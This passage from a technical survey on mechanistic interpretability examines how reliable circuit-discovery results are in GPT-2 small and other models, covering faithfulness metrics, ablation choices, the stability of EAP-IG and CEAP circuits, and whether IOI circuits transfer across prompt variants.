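is large. Removing $K$ first matters because self-repair can hide a head's contribution. All 26 heads passed, but the bar was low. The weakest changed the logit difference by about 1% of the model's total, or 0.04, and Wang and colleagues had looked for a favourable $K$ for each head.

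"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a "naive" circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, two induction heads and one duplicate-token head. This circuit had half as many heads as the published one and a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness. Removing random subsets of heads and whole classes of heads was enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete. The greedy search, however, produced similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

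### A percentage without limits

Researchers often quote faithfulness as a ratio instead of a gap. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100\%$$

The faithfulness score can go above 100% or below zero. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.5 would recover 126% of GPT-2 small's 3.56, and one with a difference of −0.5, which favours the wrong name, would recover −14%. A circuit can score above 100%, favouring the right name more strongly than the full model does, if it omits heads that reduce the logit difference, such as the negative name movers. A score of 126% is therefore no better a match to the model than 74%.

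The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. When the model's logits for the two names are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the percentage can be enormous. A few of Miller and colleagues' prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

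Researchers who search for circuits automatically often fix a target score and report the smallest circuit that reaches it. Their conclusions can depend on the target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one, both with the same 32,491-edge graph as GPT-2 small. On IOI, both models needed the same number of edges to reach a score of 85%, but the adversarially trained model needed substantially fewer to reach 90% or 95%.

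### How far the procedure moves the score

Miller and colleagues compared the testing procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The procedures differed in whether they ablated components or edges, which values they substituted and whether they treated token positions separately, among other choices. Miller and colleagues then varied such choices on the published IOI circuit.

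| Change to the IOI test | Effect on the percentage recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | substantially higher |
| Substitute values from random prompts instead of averages | lower (not statistically significant for edges) |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | steadily higher |
| Test prompts in the order BABA instead of ABBA | higher |
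| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested the circuit by ablating heads. The test closest to their claim ablates every edge outside the circuit, position by position. The median faithfulness score on that test was well over 100%. Ablating edges removes more of the model than ablating heads, because it also cuts connections between the circuit's heads that aren't part of the circuit. Presumably some of those connections had been reducing the logit difference.

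Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two circuits from other models. One circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in Python documentation (the docstring task). Under edge ablation, this circuit gave the right answer much more often when the ablated edges carried average values than when they carried values from other prompts. Restricting the circuit to its published token positions lowered the scores so much that they think significant computation also happens at other positions.

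The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was 0% when the substituted values came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which is a clear case of spoofing. The purpose of the original study was only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the low score doesn't refute the study.

According to Miller and colleagues, the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. They demonstrate this with a tiny model compiled from a program, whose mechanism is therefore known. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing the edge's values with those from another prompt preserves this information, so the circuit needs to include the edge only under zero ablation, which destroys it. Similarly, mean ablation preserves whatever makes GPT-2 small predict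 a name at all in an IOI sentence, so the 87% measures only the choice between the two names.

This explains why different kinds of ablation can give different scores without any of them being wrong. But scores also change with the order of averaging and the number of prompts averaged, which have nothing to do with how GPT-2 small works. A difference of a few points between circuits from two papers is therefore weak evidence that one circuit is more faithful, unless the papers used the same procedure.

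### Tests against random circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what an unremarkable circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the model on about half the prompts, and lower on the other half.
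- **Independence:** once an experimenter removes the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the experimenter has added.

They applied these tests to six circuits, two of them in compiled models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
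|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (two-layer model) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (four-layer model) | fail | fail | unclear |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper gives conflicting results. Its main results list a pass, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges are significant.

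Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against a circuit, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. To pass, a circuit had to outscore the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The IOI circuit did so on 24% and the greater-than circuit on 7%. But a circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail just as clearly as a useless one. The failures on independence are more informative, because they show that some information relevant to each task remains outside the circuit.

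Both circuits failed on minimality, and Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' minimality test had not revealed the IOI circuit's unnecessary edges because it examined heads rather than edges and allowed a different $K$ for each head.

In an easier test, both GPT-2 small circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large can easily miss something essential. If a task had only 30 indispensable edges and an experimenter kept each edge with a probability of 90%, all 30 would survive about 4% of the time. The result does rule out that the published circuits are arbitrary subsets of the model.

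Shi and colleagues also tested the circuits by removing them. When they replaced activations with values from altered prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit changed the score more than removing the entire model did. This can happen if the remaining parts push the output towards a wrong answer, whereas a fully ablated model has no preference. For example, if the logit difference is 3.5 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and −1 with only the circuit ablated, removing the circuit changes the score by 4.5 and removing everything changes it by only 3.5. The effect disappeared under zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

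### Ordinary prompts on which the circuit fails

An average can also hide complete failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. These are the worst cases among ordinary prompts, not prompts crafted to make the circuit fail. For each of a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, it runs the circuit on the clean prompt, replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and measures the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

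| KL divergence | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs: average | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Matched pairs: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 |
| Matched pairs: maximum | 8.83 | 0.60 |
| Any pairs: average | 5.15 | 2.09 |
| Any pairs: maximum | 14.64 | 5.31 |

In matched IOI pairs, only the names differ between the two prompts, as in the original tests. If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean the circuit gave that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a probability of about 0.015%.

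When the circuit fails on matched pairs, it reverses the full model's prediction. In one sentence, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. GPT-2 small predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" by a wide margin. In all ten of the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit predicts the repeated name, the mistake the mechanism is supposed to prevent.

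Seven of those ten sentences are about a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they haven't tested this, and sentences about basketballs are also among the worst cases. Still, Wang and colleagues' explanation gives the object no role, so any consistent effect of the object means the explanation is incomplete.

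When the pairs are unmatched, the corrupted prompt can also have a different place and object, and the IOI circuit does much worse. Its top prediction is often "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider this test fair because the published mechanism doesn't use the place or object. But KL divergence covers every word in the vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues only set out to explain the choice between two names, so the matched failures are stronger evidence against the circuit.

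The greater-than circuit performed well. On matched pairs, its worst cases involved sentences starting in 1520, where the model's top prediction was "30" and the circuit's was "21", both of which are valid. On unmatched pairs, the worst cases had a very late start year, such as 1694, and a corrupted prompt ending in "01". The valid answers to the two prompts differ most in these cases, so a large divergence is unsurprising.

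### Parts that every task needs

A circuit can also be faithful because it contains parts that the model needs for almost any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG ranked highest. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

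These circuits looked good by the usual standards. About 89% of the components picked for a typical prompt were also in the task's circuit, and for most tasks ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating random components of the same types. But on average, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With another attribution method, RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

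This is because the circuits consist largely of the same components. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

Circuits made of individual MLP units were much more specific than circuits made of whole components, with a difference of 27 to 29 points, but typically only about 4% of the units picked for a prompt were in the task's circuit. Li and Subramani conclude that whole components are too coarse to isolate a task, while single units are too fine to describe one.

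These findings don't apply directly to the published IOI circuit, which contains no MLP blocks, but they matter more for automated searches of GPT-2 small that include them. The first MLP block, for example, would probably appear in the circuit for almost any task. Its presence in two circuits would raise their Jaccard index without showing that the tasks use the same method. A useful check, which a faithfulness score doesn't include, is to ablate a circuit and measure how much performance drops on unrelated tasks.

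### When pruning finds a circuit the model doesn't use

A high faithfulness score is least reliable when a search has optimised for it, as a dispute over weight-sparse transformers illustrates. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to find circuits for narrow tasks. The resulting circuits were small and easy to interpret. A replication largely confirmed this but also gave reasons to doubt that the models work the way their circuits do.

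The replication first tested pruning on a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, which needed about 10 nodes (here, single activations). It then tested a nonsense version in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training on ordinary text wouldn't teach a model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. With thousands of activations to choose from, pruning can find a combination of removals whose side effects happen to produce the desired answer.

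Another test used a simplified version of IOI in which the model should end the sentence with "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name, and pruning often found circuits that did this. When both names had the same gender, these circuits were almost always wrong, while the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%. The circuits had therefore scored well by using a method that the model can't have been relying on.

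This evidence has limits. The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes as the sensible one, so circuit size is still somewhat informative. The replication replaced removed activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zeros may have made the circuits smaller and less faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning procedure, not against training models with sparse weights.

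For GPT-2 small, the same concern applies to optimisation methods such as edge pruning. It applies less to the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues chose its heads mainly by path patching and used the faithfulness score as a check. Any optimised circuit should at least be tested on kinds of prompts that the search never used.

### What a high score supports

A high faithfulness score best supports a claim about where the model carries information. If 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference when the outputs of the other 118 are replaced with averages, those 26 carry most of the information the model needs to choose between the names. This result applies only to the prompts, ablation and measure tested, with every MLP block running. It doesn't follow that the other 118 heads are irrelevant, as the failures on independence and completeness show, or that the 26 matter only for IOI.

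A faithfulness score tests a circuit's connections only if the experimenter ablated edges rather than whole heads. Wang and colleagues ablated heads and left every connection among the remaining 26 in place, so their score of 87% would have been the same whatever connections they had drawn. Edge ablation tests the connections only as a group. The greater-than circuit kept its score after losing half its edges, so a good score is weak evidence for any single edge.

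A faithfulness score also cannot confirm what the heads do, because it would not change if someone swapped the labels "induction" and "S-inhibition" in the IOI circuit. The results on the kiss and necklace sentences do provide evidence about the heads' supposed roles, and the published account did not predict those results.

A high faithfulness score is no evidence that a circuit is unique. Wang and colleagues' naive circuit has 13 heads and their published one has 26, yet both reproduce most of the logit difference. A researcher who had found only the smaller circuit would have reported a recovery of about 97%, and that score would have given them no reason to look for the other 13 heads.

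## Repeating discovery with new prompts, new settings and retrained models

A faithfulness score describes one circuit from one search. Running the search again may produce a different circuit, and what the difference means depends on what changed. If a researcher keeps GPT-2 small's weights and changes only the sample of prompts or the search settings, the difference comes from the method. If the researcher rewords the prompts, the model itself may be processing the new wording differently. Repeating the search on a retrained copy of the model tests whether the circuit is typical of networks like GPT-2 small or an accident of one training run.

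### How much one edge's effect varies

Most search methods score an edge by averaging its effect over many prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI and greater-than prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. In EAP's estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

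An edge's effect can vary from sentence to sentence even when it is measured correctly, and averaging over enough prompts still gives a precise score. But when a researcher cuts off the ranked list of edges, small errors in the scores can change which edges the circuit includes, mostly among those near the cut-off. Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95. If the effects vary independently, each with a standard deviation of half its mean, a search over 100 prompts will rank the wrong edge higher about a quarter of the time. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the error rate rises to more than a third. With 1,000 prompts and the smaller standard deviation, it falls to about 1%.

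### New samples of prompts

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG. For the bootstrap, they built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so each repeated some prompts and left out others. They also generated new datasets for the same tasks, and paraphrased the prompts. They ran all of these tests on GPT-2 small and two Llama models of about a billion parameters. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

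| What changed | All models and tasks | GPT-2 small, IOI | GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.89 | not tested |

The paper's average of 0.561 is a poor guide to GPT-2 small, which was more stable than the Llama models on IOI. With default settings, the search returned an IOI circuit of 20 edges. Two circuits of that size with an index of 0.67 share 16 edges. The perfect score on subject-verb agreement is weak evidence of stability, because that circuit consisted of a single edge under nearly every setting.

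Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The one-edge circuit meets this threshold, but the IOI circuit does not. Two 20-edge circuits would have to share about 18 edges to meet it, while swapping a single edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.75. A fixed threshold is therefore hard to apply without also reporting the circuit's size.

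The IOI circuit would pass on new datasets, and it's unclear why these gave much better agreement than the bootstrap. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts. But a new dataset is also a sample, and in theory its averages should vary about as much as those of a bootstrap sample of the same size. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of prompts. Until someone explains the gap, neither 0.67 nor 0.88 can be treated as the definitive stability of the IOI circuit.

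In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used EAP-IG to look for circuits that distinguish living from lifeless things. For example, a model should predict a word like "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a word like "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". They repeated the search on three randomly chosen sets of prompts in GPT-2 small and three newer models. The circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 and reached the same faithfulness at the same size.

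That looks like a contradiction of the 0.561, but the closer comparison is with the new datasets, where GPT-2 small's IOI circuits had an index of 0.88. The animacy study also made several choices that favour stability:

- Every sentence followed the same template.
- Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs of prompts on which the model favoured the right kind of word both times (about half of them, for GPT-2 small), and ran discovery only on those with a clear margin.
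- They measured the output as an average over hundreds of living and lifeless nouns, so the quirks of any one word largely cancelled out.
- Each search used 500 pairs from a pool of fewer than 5,000, so two random sets would have had at least a tenth of their pairs in common.

The animacy circuits were also large, at 7–13% of the edges in every model except Qwen 3. Size alone can't explain the overlap, since two random circuits with 10% of the edges would have an index of only about 0.05. Generic components might explain some of it, since the first MLP block was by far the most important component in GPT-2 small's animacy circuit.

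Three runs provide little evidence about rare failures. The animacy circuits were stable across samples, but they transferred unevenly when Punzo and colleagues tested them on related animacy tasks.

### New settings for the search

Researchers also have to choose how to estimate each edge's effect, how to combine the estimates over prompts and what to substitute for the original activations. Méloux and colleagues varied these choices for IOI in GPT-2 small and kept the data fixed. "Circuit error" in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and Jaccard indices in the paper.

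| Search | Edges | Shared with the standard circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EAP-IG | 20 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Median effect over prompts instead of the sum | 20 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Average values instead of corrupted ones | 20 | 20 | 0.12 |
| Separate averages for each token position | 21 | 18 | 0.14 |
| Gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts only | 19 | 16 | 0.11 |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 0.10 |
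| EAP-IG, blending activations instead of inputs | 5 | 1 | 0.10 |

Replacing corrupted activations with averages produced the same 20 edges, though this choice can change a faithfulness score a good deal. Computing gradients by blending activations instead of inputs gave a circuit that shared only one edge with the standard one.

The error column doesn't show which circuit is better, because the test is easy enough for very different circuits to pass equally well. Five edges did as well as 20, and on subject-verb agreement a 21-edge circuit and a one-edge circuit that shared no edges had errors of 0.05 and 0.06.

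Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any of these circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. They report that seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, but their list of frequencies contains only four edges above 80% and seven above 70%.

Méloux and colleagues rightly present this as evidence of instability, but the searches were also far from random. Judging by the published frequencies, the circuits averaged at least 29 edges each, and 330 random sets of about that size would together have included roughly 8,500 different edges. The searches instead selected edges from a small region of the graph, though the selection within that region varied.

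The frequencies give mixed support to the hand-made greater-than circuit, whose MLP blocks survive changes of setting best. The two most common edges run from MLP block 10 to the logits (in 92% of circuits) and from MLP block 9 to MLP block 10 (89%), which fits the published account that blocks 8 to 11 perform the comparison. But none of the 50 most common edges involves the published circuit's heads 5.5, 6.9 or 7.10. Head 9.9, best known as a name mover in IOI, has an edge to the logits in 84% of the circuits.

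The circuits found in GPT-2 small also depend on the strength of the corruption. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with Gaussian noise at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, and the circuits changed with the amplitude. Their overlap was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. Small and large disturbances may travel through different edges. If so, each search is right for its own amplitude, but the circuit it finds is narrower in scope than its name suggests.

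### Reducing the noise in EAP-IG

Results can be unstable even if the model has a single right circuit. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data couldn't single out one circuit. Some of the variation they measured could come from small samples or errors in the gradient estimates, and better methods could remove that part.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* shows that they can remove some of it. The paper proposes conductance-based EAP, or CEAP, a small change to EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. Let $a^k$ be an activation on some edge after $k$ steps, and $g^k$ the gradient of the performance measure with respect to that activation. The two scores are

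$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(a^{k+1}-a^k\right)g^k$$

and an edge's total score adds these up over all the numbers the edge carries. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation had moved by the same amount at each step. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation really moved during that step.

The difference matters when an activation changes most at a point where changing it has no effect. The table adapts a counterexample from the paper, with two edges whose contributions add together. Each cell in the step columns gives the change in activation times the gradient.

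| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | True contribution | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1 × 1 | 3 × 0 | 1 × 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Edge B | 3 × ⅓ | 3 × ⅓ | 3 × ⅓ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Edge A's activation moves by 5 in total and has an average gradient of 2/3, so EAP-IG scores it 3.3 and ranks it above B. Most of that movement happened in step 2, where it contributed nothing to the output. CEAP scores A at 2, its true contribution. The two methods agree when an activation moves at a constant rate, as edge B's does.

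The paper proves that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their contributions add up like this, whereas EAP-IG may not. The proof doesn't cover edges that interact, such as two edges that are each enough to produce the same answer, and real circuits contain many of these.

To test stability, the experimenters drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits at many sizes, separately for each template. They tested subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. Across prompt sets, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. The paper plots the GPT-2 small results for each task and template but gives no overall figure for the improvement, so it's safest to say that CEAP improves stability unevenly.

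A method could be perfectly stable by returning the same edges for every task, so the experimenters also checked faithfulness. CEAP was no worse than EAP-IG on faithfulness, but it had no consistent advantage. At least some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found therefore came from the estimator and isn't evidence about GPT-2 small. It is still unclear how much instability would remain with a perfect estimator.

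### Extreme scores on single prompts

Circuits can also look unstable because their faithfulness varies widely from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of percent for a few IOI prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces most of these extremes to how researchers calculate the score.

Let $Q$ be the change in the performance measure when the input goes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The paper defines unfaithfulness as

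$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

so zero is ideal. On one subject-verb prompt, a circuit of just 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, and adding more edges sent it up to about 80.

The extremes persisted when the experimenters found a separate circuit for each prompt, which suggests that they didn't arise only because a circuit averaged over many prompts fits some of them badly. Large values of $U$ occurred mostly on prompts where the model's $Q$ was close to zero, which also inflates the percentages. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

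Division by a small number is only part of the explanation, because a circuit's response could in principle shrink in proportion to the model's. It doesn't, which the paper attributes to "selective contribution scaling". When a prompt produces a strong response, the important edges contribute much more than usual, while the many minor edges contribute about the same as always. In an invented example, the important edges contribute 0.90 on one prompt and 0.10 on another, while the minor edges contribute 0.10 on both. A circuit made of only the important edges recovers 90% of the first response and 50% of the second, although it omits the same 0.10 each time.

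The practical remedy is to average the responses over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with almost no response can't dominate. This settles one of the arbitrary choices that Miller and colleagues identified. But dividing by a tiny response doesn't explain every bad result on a single prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found sentences about kisses and necklaces on which the IOI circuit favoured the wrong name by a wide margin, and they measured KL divergence, which involves no such division.

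### New templates for the same task

Researchers have to compare prompt templates to find out whether a circuit depends on the wording, because resampling prompts that share the same wording can't show this. Differences between templates are also harder to attribute to noise than differences between resamples.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports the sharpest split between circuits found with different prompts. It used CEAP to find a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts written in many templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

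The list of templates suggests a reason. In six of the 15 basic patterns, the noun that controls the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent", so the model already has the information it needs at the position where it makes the prediction. In the other nine, the noun comes earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", so attention heads have to move the information to that position. If this difference is what separates the groups, GPT-2 small handles subject-verb agreement as two different tasks, although grammarians treat it as one. This would also explain the one-edge circuit that Méloux and colleagues found, since their prompts used only a single noun.

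The experimenters also ran each of those two example sentences with the other's circuit. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the "parent" sentence, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. With only the "senators" circuit active, the difference was −0.22, so the wrong forms were more probable. But the "parent" circuit worked fairly well on the "senators" sentence. The difference there was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model, so the mechanisms behind the two sentences cannot be entirely separate.

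The paper concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. The subject-verb result doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The 30 prompt templates (15 patterns, each with a singular and a plural form) fell into only two groups. If new templates mostly fall into existing groups, a researcher could describe a task with a handful of circuits. Nobody yet has a way to predict which group a new template will join.

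The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small also fell into separate groups. Franco and colleagues had already found with ACC++ that IOI circuits divide by the order of the names. The IOI circuits in the CEAP experiment deserve less confidence, because their average unfaithfulness for single prompts stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the graph.

#### Whether a circuit works on another variant

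A researcher may care more about whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another than about how much the two sets' circuits overlap. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by writing several variants of four tasks. The IOI variants reversed the order of the names, used the passive voice, added a third person, inserted an extra sentence or replaced names with labels such as "Person X". They ran EAP-IG on each variant, kept the top 5% of edges and tested each circuit on prompts from the other variant in a pair. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on those prompts than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

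| Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Sequence completion, GPT-2 small | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| IOI, all three models | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All tasks, all three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

(The other models were Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. Sequence completion means continuing a repeated list of names.)

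In GPT-2 small, no pair of IOI variants had fully interchangeable circuits. A circuit counts as failing to transfer even if the shortfall is modest, as long as it exceeds the noise. One-way transfer is the least informative outcome, because it could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that two different mechanisms share some edges. Only pairs where neither circuit transfers are strong evidence for different mechanisms, and GPT-2 small had one such pair.

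The Jaccard index was a weak predictor of transfer. Over all tasks and models, the median was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred. An index of 0.55 is therefore little help in judging whether two circuits can replace each other.

Rai and colleagues also showed how a search can hide such differences. They ran a single search on an equal mix of prompts from two unrelated tasks. The resulting circuit was about as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit, although the separate circuits did poorly on each other's prompts. Between 88% and 99% of its edges, depending on the tasks, the model and the method, came from one or both of the separate circuits. The search had combined two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score did not reveal this.

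A stability check could easily miss it too. If every new sample contains the same mixture of templates, the search will keep returning the same blend. An average index of 0.9 would show that the blend is reproducible, but it wouldn't show that GPT-2 small has one mechanism for the whole task.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their individual edge scores before searching for circuits. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Some of the IOI groups also matched particular variants, such as the one with three people. Within a single task, the approach worked best for pairs in which neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were no more consistent in structure than circuits from random groups.

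#### Repeating both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about IOI in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They extended a test from the original study by adding sentences that repeat the correct name. If "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, both names occur twice, so a procedure that eliminates repeated names has no name left to choose. They called these prompts DoubleIO, and prompts that mention Mary a third time TripleIO.

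| Prompts | Logit difference: full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model did worse on these prompts but still usually scored "Mary" higher than the other name. The published circuit outperformed the full model, with faithfulness rising to 129% on DoubleIO and 259% on TripleIO. This is a warning sign, because these prompts should defeat the algorithm that the circuit supposedly implements.

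Nainani and colleagues traced the cause to the ablation test itself. The published circuit allows information to reach the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". With everything outside the circuit ablated, those heads can no longer detect that "Mary" is repeated too. The S-inhibition heads therefore suppress "John" every time, and the circuit predicts "Mary". In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention about evenly between the two repeated names.

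They then restored some of the missing paths. Adding 10 edges from the second "Mary" brought the DoubleIO circuit to 77% of the model's logit difference, and adding another 10 from the third "Mary" brought the TripleIO circuit to about the same level. They count 110 edges in the ordinary circuit, 120 in the DoubleIO circuit and 130 in the TripleIO circuit, so the ordinary circuit has an index of 0.92 with DoubleIO and 0.85 with TripleIO.

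These indices are high partly because Nainani and colleagues started with the published circuit and added to it, so all 26 heads and all 110 edges were bound to survive. Path patching, which they reran over every head in the model, gives better evidence. On the new prompts, the same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new head stood out. That supports the claim that GPT-2 small uses the same heads for DoubleIO. But faithfulness is 77%, compared with 90% on ordinary prompts, so the added edges are unlikely to be a complete explanation.

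Nainani and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small does much better on DoubleIO when "Mary" comes before "John" (a logit difference of 2.8 instead of 1.2). They link this to previous-token head 2.2. From the word after a name, the head gives that name about 0.57 of its attention if the name came first in the sentence, but only about 0.26 if it came second. The label "previous-token head" leaves out this preference, which may help determine which name the model suppresses.

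The optimism of Nainani and colleagues and the failed transfers in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery* conflict less than they seem to. If a prompt variant uses the ordinary circuit plus some extra edges, the variant's circuit should work on ordinary prompts, but the ordinary circuit may fall short on the variant. This one-way transfer is the usual result for IOI in GPT-2 small. The two studies also define failure differently. Rai and colleagues count only shortfalls, so a circuit that scored 129% would have passed their test, while Nainani and colleagues treated the same overshoot as a failure to match the model.

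The evidence so far favours a shared set of heads for IOI whose connections depend on the sentence. A claim about which heads matter is therefore more likely to hold on a new template than a claim about how they connect. A direct test would be to run an automated search on DoubleIO at individual token positions, without starting from the published circuit.

### A newly trained model

None of these repetitions can show whether another training run would produce the same circuit. The Jaccard index is of little use for that question because it compares edges by the labels of their heads, and a new model could have the same mechanism with its main name mover at 9.2 instead of 9.9. Even if every role stayed in its layer and only the head numbers were shuffled at random, an edge between heads in two different layers would have a 1 in 144 chance of keeping its label. Two functionally identical circuits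 would then have an index near zero. A researcher would have to match heads by what they do, then check whether the new model has S-inhibition heads, whether they act on the queries of the name movers, and whether a name's position in the sentence still matters more than the name itself.

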